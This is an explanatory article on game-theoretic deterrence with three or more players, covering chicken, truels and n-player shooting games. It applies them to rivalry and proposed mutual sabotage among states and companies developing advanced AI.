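# Formal models of deterrence with three or more players

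## Deterrence as a game, and what a third player adds

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response whose harm to the actor would outweigh the action's benefits. Monopolists and trade unions practise it, but the theory comes mostly from the study of war. Several great powers competed for influence before 1939, but after 1945 there were only two. *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour 2000) recounts how strategists such as Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling built their theory for that two-sided world. The theory's standard models have two players.

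Many of the conflicts to which people now apply deterrence theory have more than two players. Several nuclear-armed states watch one another, and well over a dozen companies, under at least two governments, are building advanced AI. Models of such conflicts are scattered across economics, biology and political science, and their results often differ from what the two-player case would suggest. The models share a small set of tools, and one simple game can introduce most of these tools.

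### A challenger and a defender

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game, roughly, as a situation in which someone can do well only by anticipating how others will respond. The players are the people, firms or states that make the choices. A payoff is a number that records how much a player likes an outcome, and often only the order of the numbers matters.

In a game from Osborne's (2004) textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a challenger decides whether to move against a defender. The challenger might be a firm considering whether to enter a monopolist's market. If it enters, the defender either concedes or fights.

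| What happens | Challenger's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger stays out | 1 | 2 |
| The challenger comes in and the defender concedes | 2 | 1 |
| The challenger comes in and the defender fights | 0 | 0 |

A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that play never reaches. A deterrent threat such as "fight if the challenger comes in" is therefore a strategy even if no challenger ever comes in.

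A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. This game has two. In one, the challenger comes in and the defender concedes. The challenger's payoff would drop from 2 to 1 if it stayed out, and the defender's would drop from 1 to 0 if it fought. In the other, the challenger stays out because the defender plans to fight. The challenger's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if it came in, and the defender wouldn't gain by changing its plan, since it never has to act on it.

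The threat deters the challenger in that outcome, but the defender would not carry it out. If the challenger came in, the defender would get 0 for fighting and 1 for conceding, so it would concede. A challenger who can work this out ignores the threat. Game theorists therefore use a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. It is a Nash equilibrium in which every threat would still be worth carrying out if the time came to do so. In a short game, one can find it by starting at the last move and reasoning backwards. Here, only the equilibrium in which the challenger comes in and the defender concedes is subgame perfect.

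The threat works if the defender prefers fighting to conceding. Suppose conceding is worth −1 to the defender instead of 1. Fighting, at 0, is now the better reply, so the challenger would get 0 by challenging and 1 by staying out, and it stays out. Zagare and Kilgour build their theory on the observation that a threat is credible when the player who makes it would rather carry it out than back down, and that players differ in this respect. Earlier theorists had mostly assumed that nuclear war was the worst outcome for everybody. No threat of war is credible under that assumption, so they had to look for other ways to explain deterrence.

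The review article *Deterrence theory* (2010) discusses two of them. The defender can try to bind itself by destroying its own ability to concede, which changes the game and keeps the challenger out only if the defender really can no longer back down. Schelling's alternative was the threat that leaves something to chance, in which the defender threatens a step that might lead to war rather than war itself. In the original game, a challenger who puts the chance of a fight at p, and otherwise expects a concession, has an expected payoff of 2(1 − p) from entering. That is less than the 1 it gets by staying out whenever p is above one half. If a fight would leave the challenger with −8 instead of 0, any p above one tenth is enough to deter it. So the worse a war would be for the challenger, the smaller the risk needed to deter it. Robert Powell showed that such threats can form part of a subgame-perfect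 equilibrium.

The review still rejects this solution. It cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of the July 1914 crisis, the standard example of a war that nobody chose. Trachtenberg found little sign that events had slipped out of control. One war seems too little evidence for the review's conclusion. The calculation also depends on what the challenger believes, and a state can fear an accident that has never happened.

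### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

In the game above only one side can upset the status quo. When both can, the usual model is chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses face. Zagare and Kilgour give it these payoffs, with A's number first:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A drives on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

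Swerving stands for restraint. Driving on stands for attack or, in a technology race, for developing at full speed.

In two of Chicken's three Nash equilibria, one driver drives on and the other swerves; the driver who swerved would do worse by driving on. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either driver could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by driving on. This is awkward for a model of deterrence, because both superpowers left the status quo more or less alone for forty years, and that outcome is unstable in the favourite model of their rivalry.

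The remaining equilibrium is in mixed strategies, meaning each player picks an action at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose B drives on with probability p. Swerving then gives A an average of 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p, and driving on gives 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. The two are equal when p is one half. If each driver drives on half the time, neither can gain by changing, and they crash in one round out of four. Each gets an average payoff of 2.5, which is worse than the 3 each would get if both swerved.

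This can describe real behavior even if no player chooses at random. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that the same pattern arises when every player makes a definite choice but has small private reasons that the others cannot see, so the choices look random from the outside.

Zagare and Kilgour call the crossover point of one half A's critical risk, a notion they take from Daniel Ellsberg. If A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B will drive on, swerving is worth 2.6 and driving on 2.8, so A drives on. Above 50 per cent, A swerves. The crossover depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If the crash is worth −7 instead of 1, the crossover falls to one tenth, and in the mixed equilibrium the drivers crash in one round out of a hundred on average. A worse crash makes the drivers more cautious in this equilibrium, but the chance of a crash never falls to zero.

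The prisoner's dilemma differs from chicken in the order of the two worst outcomes. The worst outcome in chicken is a collision, while in the prisoner's dilemma it is being the only player to show restraint. In the table above, this means giving 1 to a player who holds back alone and 2 to each player when neither holds back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) writes the order as T > R > P > S: the temptation to defect alone, the reward for joint cooperation, the punishment for joint defection, and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. Chicken swaps the last two, so its order is T > R > S > P.

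After the swap, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, both defect and get 2, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Deterrence therefore works differently in the two games. In chicken, a player who convinces the other that it will drive on makes the other swerve, so threats and commitments are useful. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, A has no reason to cooperate, whatever it expects B to do. Only later rounds or some further punishment can give A a reason.

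### What two players leave out

Zagare and Kilgour remark that chicken, as a two-person game, mirrors a world of two superpowers. They also report John Mearsheimer's view that such a world is more peaceful than one with many great powers, partly because it has fewer pairs of states that could go to war. Two players make one pair, three make three, and n players make n(n − 1)/2. But counting pairs treats the world as a set of two-player games, so it misses what can happen only among three or more players.

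A player with more than one rival has to choose a target. In a truel, a duel among three, each shooter must decide which of the other two to fire at, and the two less accurate shooters may both target the most accurate one.

A bystander can also gain from a fight. When the two largest firms in a market exhaust each other in a price war, the third firm picks up their customers.

When there are several possible defenders, one of them has to choose to punish the challenger. Suppose the game has two defenders, and a fight drives the challenger off, leaving 1.5 to the defender that fought and 2 to the one that watched. If neither fights, each is left with 1. Either defender would fight if it were alone, since 1.5 is more than 1, so each has a credible threat by the test of subgame perfection. Together they are less of a deterrent, because each does best when the other one fights, and the challenger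 may reasonably hope that neither will.

Finally, players can deviate as a group, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out because it requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For example, three countries might sign a fishing quota that none would break alone, but two of them might still profit from breaking it together.

### The threat to sabotage a rival's AI

The best-known application of deterrence theory to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that races towards it alone endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it loses control of the system, everyone is at risk, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. The rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it is finished.

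They have many ways to do so, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange as a ladder. Spying is at the bottom. Next is covert sabotage, in which hackers degrade a training run or an insider tampers with the chips. Then come open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them, followed by physical strikes and, at the top, wider hostilities. A state that expects such a response will not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they argue that AI superpowers are already in it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* urges policymakers to implement the strategy.

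In the terms of the first game, the bid for superintelligence is the challenge and sabotage is the fight. The proposal depends on a defender that would rather fight than concede, and there is a fair case that it has one. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack and undoes none of the damage, whereas sabotage comes before the project is complete and might prevent the loss altogether. The milder forms of sabotage also take few resources, while protecting against sabotage takes more. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. They also propose that states make their ladders of escalation known and allow inspections, so that the threat is clear and nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.

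Whether the danger of a joint race is enough to restrain states without sabotage depends on which of the two games the race resembles. If states fear a shared catastrophe more than they fear losing, they are playing chicken, and seeing a determined rival may make them slow down. If they fear losing more, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and will race regardless. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about the second case, in which officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In that case, sabotage supplies the outside punishment that a prisoner's dilemma lacks.

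In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three premises. For simplicity, he casts the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will sabotage American projects, enough to delay them by at least six months.
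3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

He gives the premises probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent. Each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold, so multiplying them gives the overall probability, about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, and the product is sensitive to them; 80 per cent for each premise would give 51 per cent. He treats separately whether such a standoff would be good, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be and how much a delay would help to make AI safe.

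The premises form a game that one solves by working backwards from the last move. If China expects the United States to escalate rather than back down, sabotage looks worse to China, and if the United States foresees that hesitation, it races. Delaney notes this dependence and collects objections to each step. Even a superintelligent system might fail to neutralise every Chinese warhead, in which case China has less to fear. No clear line separates an acceptable project from an intolerable one, so the United States could advance in increments too small to provoke an attack. American developers might also carry on in hardened or scattered data centres. Delaney replies to the second objection that a vague threshold can deter too, since Russian pilots are careful even though they do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot. That seems right, but the example shows only that an uncertain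 threat restrains somewhat, and the proposal needs more than that.

Delaney acknowledges that his two-player game is a simplification. He points out that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States, and that Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage. If Russia joined the game, China could gain from a Russian attack without running any risk, and the United States would have to work out which of the two to blame for a covert attack.

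Hendrycks and colleagues do allow for many players in one respect, since they write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival finds the risk unacceptable. On that view, more rivals mean more deterrence. If each of five rivals would independently resort to sabotage with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. But the assumption of independence is weak, because rivals who can see one another have the same temptation as the two defenders above to let somebody else take the risk.

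### Who the players are

At the end of 2026, the United States has three leading AI developers by Gul's count (*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, 2026), and China has a changing group of dozens. *四位掌权者，四种命运* (August 2026), from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, lists four American giants: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which has merged with SpaceX. In China, Zhipu and DeepSeek are working on models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to Chang's *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (2026). Newcomers keep arriving from other industries. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* likens the latest three to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to build their own language models.

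Developers behind the frontier also count as players, because they are not far behind. The research organisation Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by four months on average. If an attack set one leader back by Delaney's threshold of six months, a developer four months behind could move in front.

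The number of players in a model should depend on who makes the decisions. If governments control what their companies build, there may be two or three players. If the companies decide for themselves, four American firms and just ten of the Chinese firms make fourteen players and 91 pairs, compared with the single pair in Delaney's argument.

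## The truel and the survival of the weakest

The truel is the standard model of how a player with two rivals chooses its target. Each of the three players has a pistol, unlimited ammunition and a fixed probability of eliminating the player it fires at, called its marksmanship. Everyone knows all three probabilities. The players take turns in a set order, skipping anyone who has been eliminated, and on each turn a player can shoot at a rival or fire into the air. Play continues until only one player remains. That player gets 1 and the others get 0, so a player's expected payoff is its probability of winning.

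In a duel under these rules, the players have nothing to decide and keep firing. The better shot tends to win unless the other goes first, but with a third player, the worst shot can be the most likely to win.

### From puzzle books to Kilgour

Clark Kinnaird's *Encyclopedia of Puzzles and Pastimes* printed the problem in 1946, and the *American Mathematical Monthly* ran a version about darts in 1948. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, in which the players shoot at one another's balloons, gives the history. Martin Shubik brought the problem into social science in 1954 with his essay "Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?" and coined the word "truel" in the 1960s. In Shubik's version, chance decides who shoots next. David Silverman's puzzle book *Your Move* (1971) has the example worked below. Silverman also asked whether the truel holds a lesson for international relations (Futility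 Closet, 2010).

Marc Kilgour, who later wrote *Perfect Deterrence* with Frank Zagare, developed the systematic theory of truels. His paper *The simultaneous truel* analyzes the case in which all three players fire at once, and his later papers, from 1975 and 1977, analyze players who take turns. For the turn-taking game, he worked out which choices of target form an equilibrium at each combination of accuracies. At many of those combinations, the weakest player is the most likely to survive.

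### One hit in three, two in three, and never a miss

Suppose A hits one time in three, B hits two times in three, C never misses, and they fire in the order A, B, C. As with the challenger and the defender, we solve the game by starting at the end, which here means the duels.

Let f be the chance of winning for a player with accuracy x who shoots first at an opponent with accuracy y. The first player wins immediately with probability x. If both miss, which happens with probability (1 − x)(1 − y), they are back where they started. So f = x + (1 − x)(1 − y)f, which gives

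f = x / (x + y − xy).

Against B, A wins with probability 3/7 if A shoots first and 1/7 if B shoots first. Against C, A wins with probability 1/3 if A shoots first, because A gets only one shot, and has no chance if C shoots first.

When all three players are alive and C's turn comes, C shoots B, because it then faces one shot from A, which it survives with probability 2/3. If it shot A instead, it would face one shot from B, which it would survive with probability 1/3. B expects this and knows that it will die unless it hits C first, so B shoots C.

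If A fires into the air, B hits C with probability 2/3, and A then has the first shot in a duel with B. If B misses, C eliminates B, and A has one shot at C. A's chance of winning is

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63.

B wins with probability 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, and C with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63. The perfect shot comes last.

Flitney and Abbott also calculate in *Quantum two and three person duels* that A is less likely to win after shooting at either opponent. The table gives A's chance of winning after each kind of first shot.

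| A's first shot | If it hits | If it misses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | – | 25/63 | 25/63, or 40% |
| At C | 1/7 | 25/63 | 59/189, or 31% |
| At B | 0 | 25/63 | 50/189, or 26% |

If A shoots at a rival and misses, it is as well off as if it had fired into the air. A hit leaves A worse off, because the surviving rival shoots next and has only A to target.

A benefits because the two stronger players are each other's greatest threat, so they fire at each other rather than at A. A also gets the first shot at whichever of them survives, which partly makes up for its poor aim. C's low chance of winning depends much more on the firing order. If C fired first, it would eliminate B and win with a probability of 67 per cent, while A's chance would fall only from 40 to 33 per cent.

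In the language of deterrence, a threat restrains A and nobody else. If A eliminates one rival, the other will shoot at A, and that threat is credible because shooting A is then the only way to win. B and C can't restrain each other in this way. Each one's ability to shoot is the other's reason to shoot first. (If all three were perfect shots and valued survival in company, nobody might fire at all.)

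Ferguson, summarising the 1948 solution, writes that the weakest player always fires into the ground while both rivals are alive. That is slightly too strong. Suppose the three hit with probability 0.2, 0.3 and 1, and again fire from weakest to strongest. The weakest player wins 27.6 per cent of the time if it fires into the air and 28.5 per cent if it shoots at the strongest. The middle player is now such a poor shot that the weakest does better to help. Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, give the exact condition. With accuracies a < b < c, the weakest player should hold its fire when

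c²(1 − b)²(1 − a) < ab² + bc(1 − ab),

and otherwise it should shoot at the strongest.

Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019), in *Truels and strategies for survival*, tested how much the weakest player gains by firing into the air. They simulated a million truels for each combination of the two weaker players' accuracies on a fine grid, with a third player who never missed. Firing into the air greatly widened the range of accuracies in which the weakest player was the most likely to survive. When it shot at a randomly chosen rival instead, it was the most likely to survive in only a narrow range.

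### When nobody knows who shoots next

The fixed order above favours the weakest player, who goes first. In Shubik's version, a random draw among the survivors decides who goes next. Toral and Amengual analysed both versions as Markov chains, which move between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here a state is the set of players still alive and, in the fixed-order game, whose turn it is.

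The random version can easily be solved by hand. In its equilibrium, every player aims at the better shot of its two rivals, which is called the strongest-opponent strategy. So A and B aim at C, and C aims at B. Firing into the air is no longer useful, because a hit doesn't guarantee the surviving rival the next shot.

The chance that a given player scores the first hit is proportional to its accuracy. C therefore scores it with probability c/(a + b + c), which removes B, and C then beats A with probability c/(a + c). If A or B scores the first hit, C is out, and B then beats A with probability b/(a + b). Multiplying through gives

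- C's chance: c² / [(a + c)(a + b + c)]
- B's chance: b / (a + b + c)
- A's chance: a(a + 2c) / [(a + c)(a + b + c)]

If everyone chose targets at random, each player's chance of surviving would be its own accuracy divided by the sum of all three accuracies. When everyone instead shoots at the strongest opponent, C's chance is multiplied by c/(a + c), A's rises by the amount C's falls, and B's is unchanged. A is more likely to survive than C if its accuracy is more than √2 − 1 times C's, or about 41 per cent.

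The next table applies both sets of rules to three groups of players. The fixed order runs from weakest to strongest, and the weakest holds its fire.

| Accuracies | Order | Weakest wins | Middle wins | Strongest wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 2/3, 1 | fixed | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| 1/3, 2/3, 1 | random | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | fixed | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | random | 37% | 33% | 30% |
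| 0.5, 0.8, 1 | fixed | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| 0.5, 0.8, 1 | random | 36% | 35% | 29% |

With random turns, the players in Silverman's puzzle finish in order of skill. The reversal persists in the other two cases because the weakest player is closer in skill to the strongest. Amengual and Toral show in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* that, in the last case, the player who never misses is the target of both rivals and so wins only 29 per cent of the time. The figure would be 63 per cent if the rivals fired at each other.

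Because a single set of accuracies can be chosen to make almost any point, the two physicists also imagined a league. They drew players with accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, put them into truels, and asked which accuracy won most often. In the random version, players with an accuracy of 1 won most often, even though opponents preferred to target them. In the fixed-order version, with the weakest going first, the most successful accuracy was about 0.57.

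In a 1997 review described in The Mathematical Tourist's *Truel in the Sun* (2020), Kilgour and Steven Brams count "the weakness of being the best marksman" among the findings that hold up well when the rules change. In the random truel, being the favourite target always lowers the strongest player's chance of survival, since c/(a + c) is less than 1, but the reduction is often too small to stop that player from being the most likely to survive.

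Ferguson asks what accuracy players would choose if they picked in turn, each knowing the earlier choices, and finds that even players who understand the truel don't all choose to be weak. In the random version, the first picks 0.5, the second picks 1, and the third picks just under 0.5. Their probabilities of winning are 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12 respectively. The third player makes itself the weakest by only a small margin because it will still have to win a duel. If they fire from weakest to strongest instead, the first picks about 0.20, the second about 0.47 and the third 1. The third player then has the best chance of winning, 42 per cent, because its rivals have chosen accuracies so low that they seldom hit it.

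### Four players and more

Amengual and Toral also simulated games with 4, 10, 25 and 50 players, who fired in random order and had accuracies again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each player aimed at the strongest rival, so everyone except the best shot aimed at the best shot. With four players, the first player eliminated most often had an accuracy near 1, and the most successful accuracy fell to about 0.45. It fell steadily towards zero as the number of players increased.

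If four players have almost identical accuracies, the strongest wins only by scoring the first hit when there are four players, again when there are three, and again when there are two. The probability of this is 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/24. Nobody aims at the weakest until only two players remain, so it wins half the time.

Amengual and Toral assumed this rule for more than three players and did not derive it, and sensible players might not follow it. In a truel of near-equals with random turns, the chances of winning are 1/6 for the strongest player, 1/3 for the middle player and 1/2 for the weakest. If the second-best of four players eliminates the best, it becomes everybody's next target and its chance is 1/6. It has a 1/3 chance if it eliminates someone weaker instead, because the others still target the best player. The third-best would rather eliminate the weakest and take its place,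 which raises its chance to 1/2.

Mastrakoulis and Kehagias (2024), in *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff*, studied the general game in which players shoot in a fixed order and may not fire into the air. They proved that with three players, each player's best strategy is to aim at the stronger rival, whatever the other two do. With more than three, they proved that an equilibrium exists in which each player shoots at the rival whose removal would leave the shooter best placed, who is often not the strongest.

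In one four-player example, the accuracies are 0.7, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the player with 0.7 goes first. If it eliminates either perfect shot, the other will eliminate it. If it eliminates the weakest player, the two perfect shots are still a threat to each other. It therefore shoots at the weakest player and wins 66 per cent of the time.

In another game, the accuracies are 0.80, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.50, and the players shoot in a circle. The 0.80 player shoots at the 0.50 player, who shoots at the 0.40 player, who shoots at the 0.85 player, who shoots at the 0.80 player. Without any agreement, the players form two pairs in which each member shoots at its partner's attacker. In a game of five players with accuracies from 0.04 to 0.25, everyone shoots at the next weaker player except the weakest, who shoots at the strongest, so the strongest has one attacker instead of four.

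Weak players do sometimes unite. When four players have accuracies of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.70, the three weak players all aim at the strong one, but the strong player still has the best chance of surviving, between 49 and 67 per cent depending on who fires first. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias regard such cases as unrepresentative.

These examples don't directly refute the simulations, because they use fixed turns and the simulations use random ones. But the near-equal case shows that the rule behind the simulations can fail with random turns too. The fifty-player result doesn't establish that a large group of players will always target the leader.

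### Leaders, seconds and laggards in AI

Applying these results to AI developers first requires deciding what counts as a shot. Marksmanship would be the ability to stop a rival's project, which differs from the ability to build a good model. A state with mediocre AI might have excellent hackers. Between states, elimination could mean the cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres that Delaney discusses. Between companies, it would have to mean something milder, such as taking so many customers, researchers or investors from a rival that the rival stops competing at the frontier. Firing into the air means being able to hurt a rival and choosing not to.

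On that reading, the leader should expect attacks from everyone and should attack the close second, while the second should attack the leader. The laggard should stay out if it can count on a turn after the other two have fought and the second is a reasonable shot. If the order of turns is unpredictable, it should join the attack on the leader.

Rival AI projects don't take turns, so random order seems to fit them better. Delaney thinks a laggard such as Russia might attack, and TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* similarly suggests that Vladimir Putin might threaten sabotage much as China would if the United States came close to superintelligence. An attack by the laggard would be a mistake in Silverman's puzzle, but it is the equilibrium strategy in Shubik's version.

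The leader would not necessarily lose. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 per cent. If the rest of the world were a single player with the remaining 10 per cent, and the ability to sabotage were proportional to computing power, the random-order formulas would give the United States a 66 per cent chance of winning, China 15 per cent and the rest of the world 19 per cent. Proportionality is a crude assumption, since a small state can buy or develop a capable hacking force. But the calculation shows that a large enough lead outweighs the disadvantage of being everyone's target, and that the second-ranked player may be worse placed than the third.

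Players in a truel keep the same accuracy throughout, but the ranking of AI companies is unstable. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that OpenAI seemed unbeatable until the autumn of 2025, then Google was the company to beat, and by the following spring Anthropic had replaced it. If the leader changes every few months, an attack on today's leader may mostly help the company that would have overtaken it anyway. Dorraki and colleagues cite an argument about business competition that may fit better. In that argument, firms that care enough about future profits each fight the strongest, so strong firms lose ground to weak ones and all of them stay in the market.

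Truel players also know exactly how well the others shoot. States have to judge their rivals' progress by watching them, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out. A laggard that others mistake for a close second loses the protection of being ignored, and a leader that hides its progress may gain that protection. Both therefore have a reason to look weaker than they are, contrary to the usual advice that a deterrent should be visible.

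The most serious mismatch is that a truel player can win only by outlasting the others, whereas an AI developer might win by finishing its project. The game can allow for this if the order stays A, B, C and C wins outright if it is still in the game when its turn comes. If A removes C, B has the first shot in the duel that follows, and A wins with probability a(1 − b)/(a + b − ab). If A holds its fire, B must hit C before A gets the first shot in the duel, so A wins with probability ab/(a + b − ab). These probabilities differ only in the factor 1 − b or b, so A should leave C to B if B is more likely than not to hit, and otherwise should attack C itself, whatever its own accuracy. In Silverman's puzzle B hits two times in three, so A would still fire into the air, but a laggard that doubts the second-ranked power could stop the leader would attack the leader itself.

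## How the rules of a truel decide whether anyone shoots

In Silverman's puzzle, the worst shot, A, has the best odds because it can fire into the air. If everyone must shoot at somebody, A aims at C, and if A hits, B shoots first in the duel that follows. Under this rule, B wins 54 per cent of the time, A 31 per cent and C 15 per cent.

That puzzle rewards only the last survivor. If players also value surviving alongside others, allowing them to fire into the air can have a larger effect and keep them all from shooting one another.

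### Three perfect shots

In Flitney and Abbott's model, a sole survivor gets a payoff of 1, a player who survives with one rival gets u₂, and each player gets u₃ if all three survive, with 0 < u₃ ≤ u₂ ≤ 1. A player who dies gets 0. Suppose that nobody misses, A, B and C take turns in that order, and ammunition is unlimited.

If A shoots B, C has the next turn. C can shoot A and get 1, or spare A and get at most u₂, with the risk that A shoots it next. So C shoots A. If A had shot C, B would have done the same. A gets 0 either way, whereas it gets u₃ if everyone fires into the air, and B and C face the same choice when their turns come. Mutual restraint is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, however small u₃ is. (It isn't the only one. If each player expects the next to shoot it whatever it does, it has nothing to lose by shooting.)

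B's pistol does not protect B here, because B would be dead before it could shoot back. C protects B because C would shoot A next, even though A has not attacked C and C has promised B nothing. Punishment is often hard to make credible because it harms the punisher, but in this truel it benefits C, who ends up alone and safe.

Three players who never miss hold their fire, but adding a fourth gives whoever moves first a reason to shoot. That player can eliminate one rival at no risk, because the three players left, including the shooter, will then hold their fire. Five players can all hold their fire, provided everyone expects the next shot to be aimed at whoever fired last. The first shooter would leave four players, and the next of them to move would shoot the first shooter.

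*King of the Hill* (Dufwenberg and Van Essen, 2016) studies a game with the same alternation. Hungry lions queue in front of a sleeping lamb. A lion that eats the lamb turns into a sleeping lamb, and the next lion can eat it. Every lion would rather go hungry than be eaten. If there is only one lion, it eats the lamb. With two, the first holds back because the second would eat it. With three, the first can eat safely because the second would then hold back for fear of the third. The lamb is safe whenever the number of lions is even.

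Players need more confidence that the others will follow this kind of reasoning when several can act at once. If all the remaining players may move in each round, a player in a group of five should follow the prediction only if it thinks each of the others is at least 86% likely to do so. When players move one at a time, 50% is enough for a group of any size.

In a 1973 paper, Donald Knuth argued that passing is optimal for everyone only when there are exactly three players. Chow (1996) says in *Archive discussion* that Knuth later agreed the paper was seriously flawed. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias leave the general game with abstention, for any number of players, to future work.

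### Last rounds and last bullets

With unlimited bullets, the three players can all survive, but this depends on C having a turn after A shoots. If each player has only one bullet, A still does best to fire into the air, but now because doing so leaves A unarmed. As The Mathematical Tourist explains, B and C then fight each other. B shoots C, the only rival who can still hurt B, and A and B survive.

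Players also shoot when the number of rounds is fixed. In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) analyse players who never miss. Each wants first to survive, then to have as few surviving rivals as possible, and then for any sole surviving rival to be the one it dislikes less. If there is one round and the players act in the order A, B, C, then C can shoot without fear of a reply. B usually prevents this by shooting C, so A and B survive. But if B and C both dislike A more than they dislike each other, A shoots whichever of them it dislikes more, and the other shoots A.

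When the rules allow two or more rounds, all the shooting happens in the first two and exactly one player survives. If one player is neither rival's main enemy, that player is always the survivor. This protects a player much as poor marksmanship does when accuracies differ.

An uncertain end makes peace possible again. Brams and Kilgour (1998), in *Backward induction is not robust*, find that players shoot from the start if the number of rounds has a limit, but may never shoot if it has none, even when the game is certain to stop eventually. Suppose that after each turn the game continues with probability δ. A player who shoots now gets u₂ if the game stops before the reply and 0 if it continues, so restraint holds when

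u₃ ≥ (1 − δ)u₂.

If u₂ is 1/2 and u₃ is 1/3, δ only needs to be 1/3, so a truel can be peaceful even if it lasts just a turn and a half on average. But if everyone knows the truel will last a thousand rounds, the model predicts that it begins with a killing. That prediction is hard to take literally, because it requires every player to reason back through a thousand rounds and trust the others to do the same.

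### How much it is worth to be the only survivor

With perfect shots and no last round, even a very large prize for surviving alone gives no player a reason to shoot first, because the first shooter never lives to collect it. The prize matters once players can miss. Suppose all three hit with probability p, fight every duel to the end, and go back to holding their fire if a shot misses while all three are alive. If A hits B, C has the first shot in the duel, and A wins it with probability (1 − p)/(2 − p). A holds its fire only if u₃ is at least that large.

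If peace among all three players is worth a third as much as sole survival, players hold their fire only if they hit their targets at least half the time. If peace is worth a tenth as much, they must hit at least eight times in nine. The more sole survival is worth relative to peace, the more accurate the bystander must be to deter a shot.

At the other extreme, players who place no value on being alone may hold their fire even without a third player. In *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (Kehagias, 2023), each of two duellists receives one unit of payoff for every turn it stays alive and nothing for killing the other. Never shooting is then an equilibrium, because a duellist gains nothing by killing a rival who never shoots. But always shooting is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs don't determine which of the two the duellists will play.

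### Firing at the same moment

In Kilgour's simultaneous truel, all the survivors fire at once in each round. They can't abstain, and each cares only about its own survival. In many cases there is a unique equilibrium in which the worst shot has the best chance of surviving.

The effect can be strong, as when A, B and C have accuracies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 and fire simultaneously for unlimited rounds. A and B aim at C, C aims at B, and none of them can gain by switching targets. A survives 51 per cent of the time, B 19 per cent and C 20 per cent, and in the remaining 10 per cent nobody does. If the same players fired one at a time in random order, A would survive only 27 per cent of the time. Simultaneous fire helps A because B and C can kill each other in the same round, leaving A as the only survivor.

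Restraint is harder to sustain in a single simultaneous round between players who never miss, because a player whose rivals hold their fire can shoot one of them without being punished. Bossert and colleagues show that the players may shoot in a circle, A at B, B at C and C at A, so that all three die. No player can save itself by changing its target. If the game has a fixed number of rounds greater than one, nobody survives in any equilibrium.

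They then ask what would happen if the players could make binding agreements, using two versions of the core, the set of outcomes that no group can improve on for all its members. In the α-core, a group can block an outcome only if it can guarantee its members something better whatever the outsiders do. In the β-core, a group can also block an outcome if it could do better by choosing its reply after seeing the outsiders' plans, so fewer outcomes qualify.

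| Order of fire | Rounds | Survivors in equilibrium | Survivors in the α-core | Survivors in the β-core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One at a time | 2 or more | 1 | 1, or no stable outcome | 1, or no stable outcome |
| Simultaneous | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 3 | 3 |
| Simultaneous | 2 or more | 0 | 1 or 3 | 3 |

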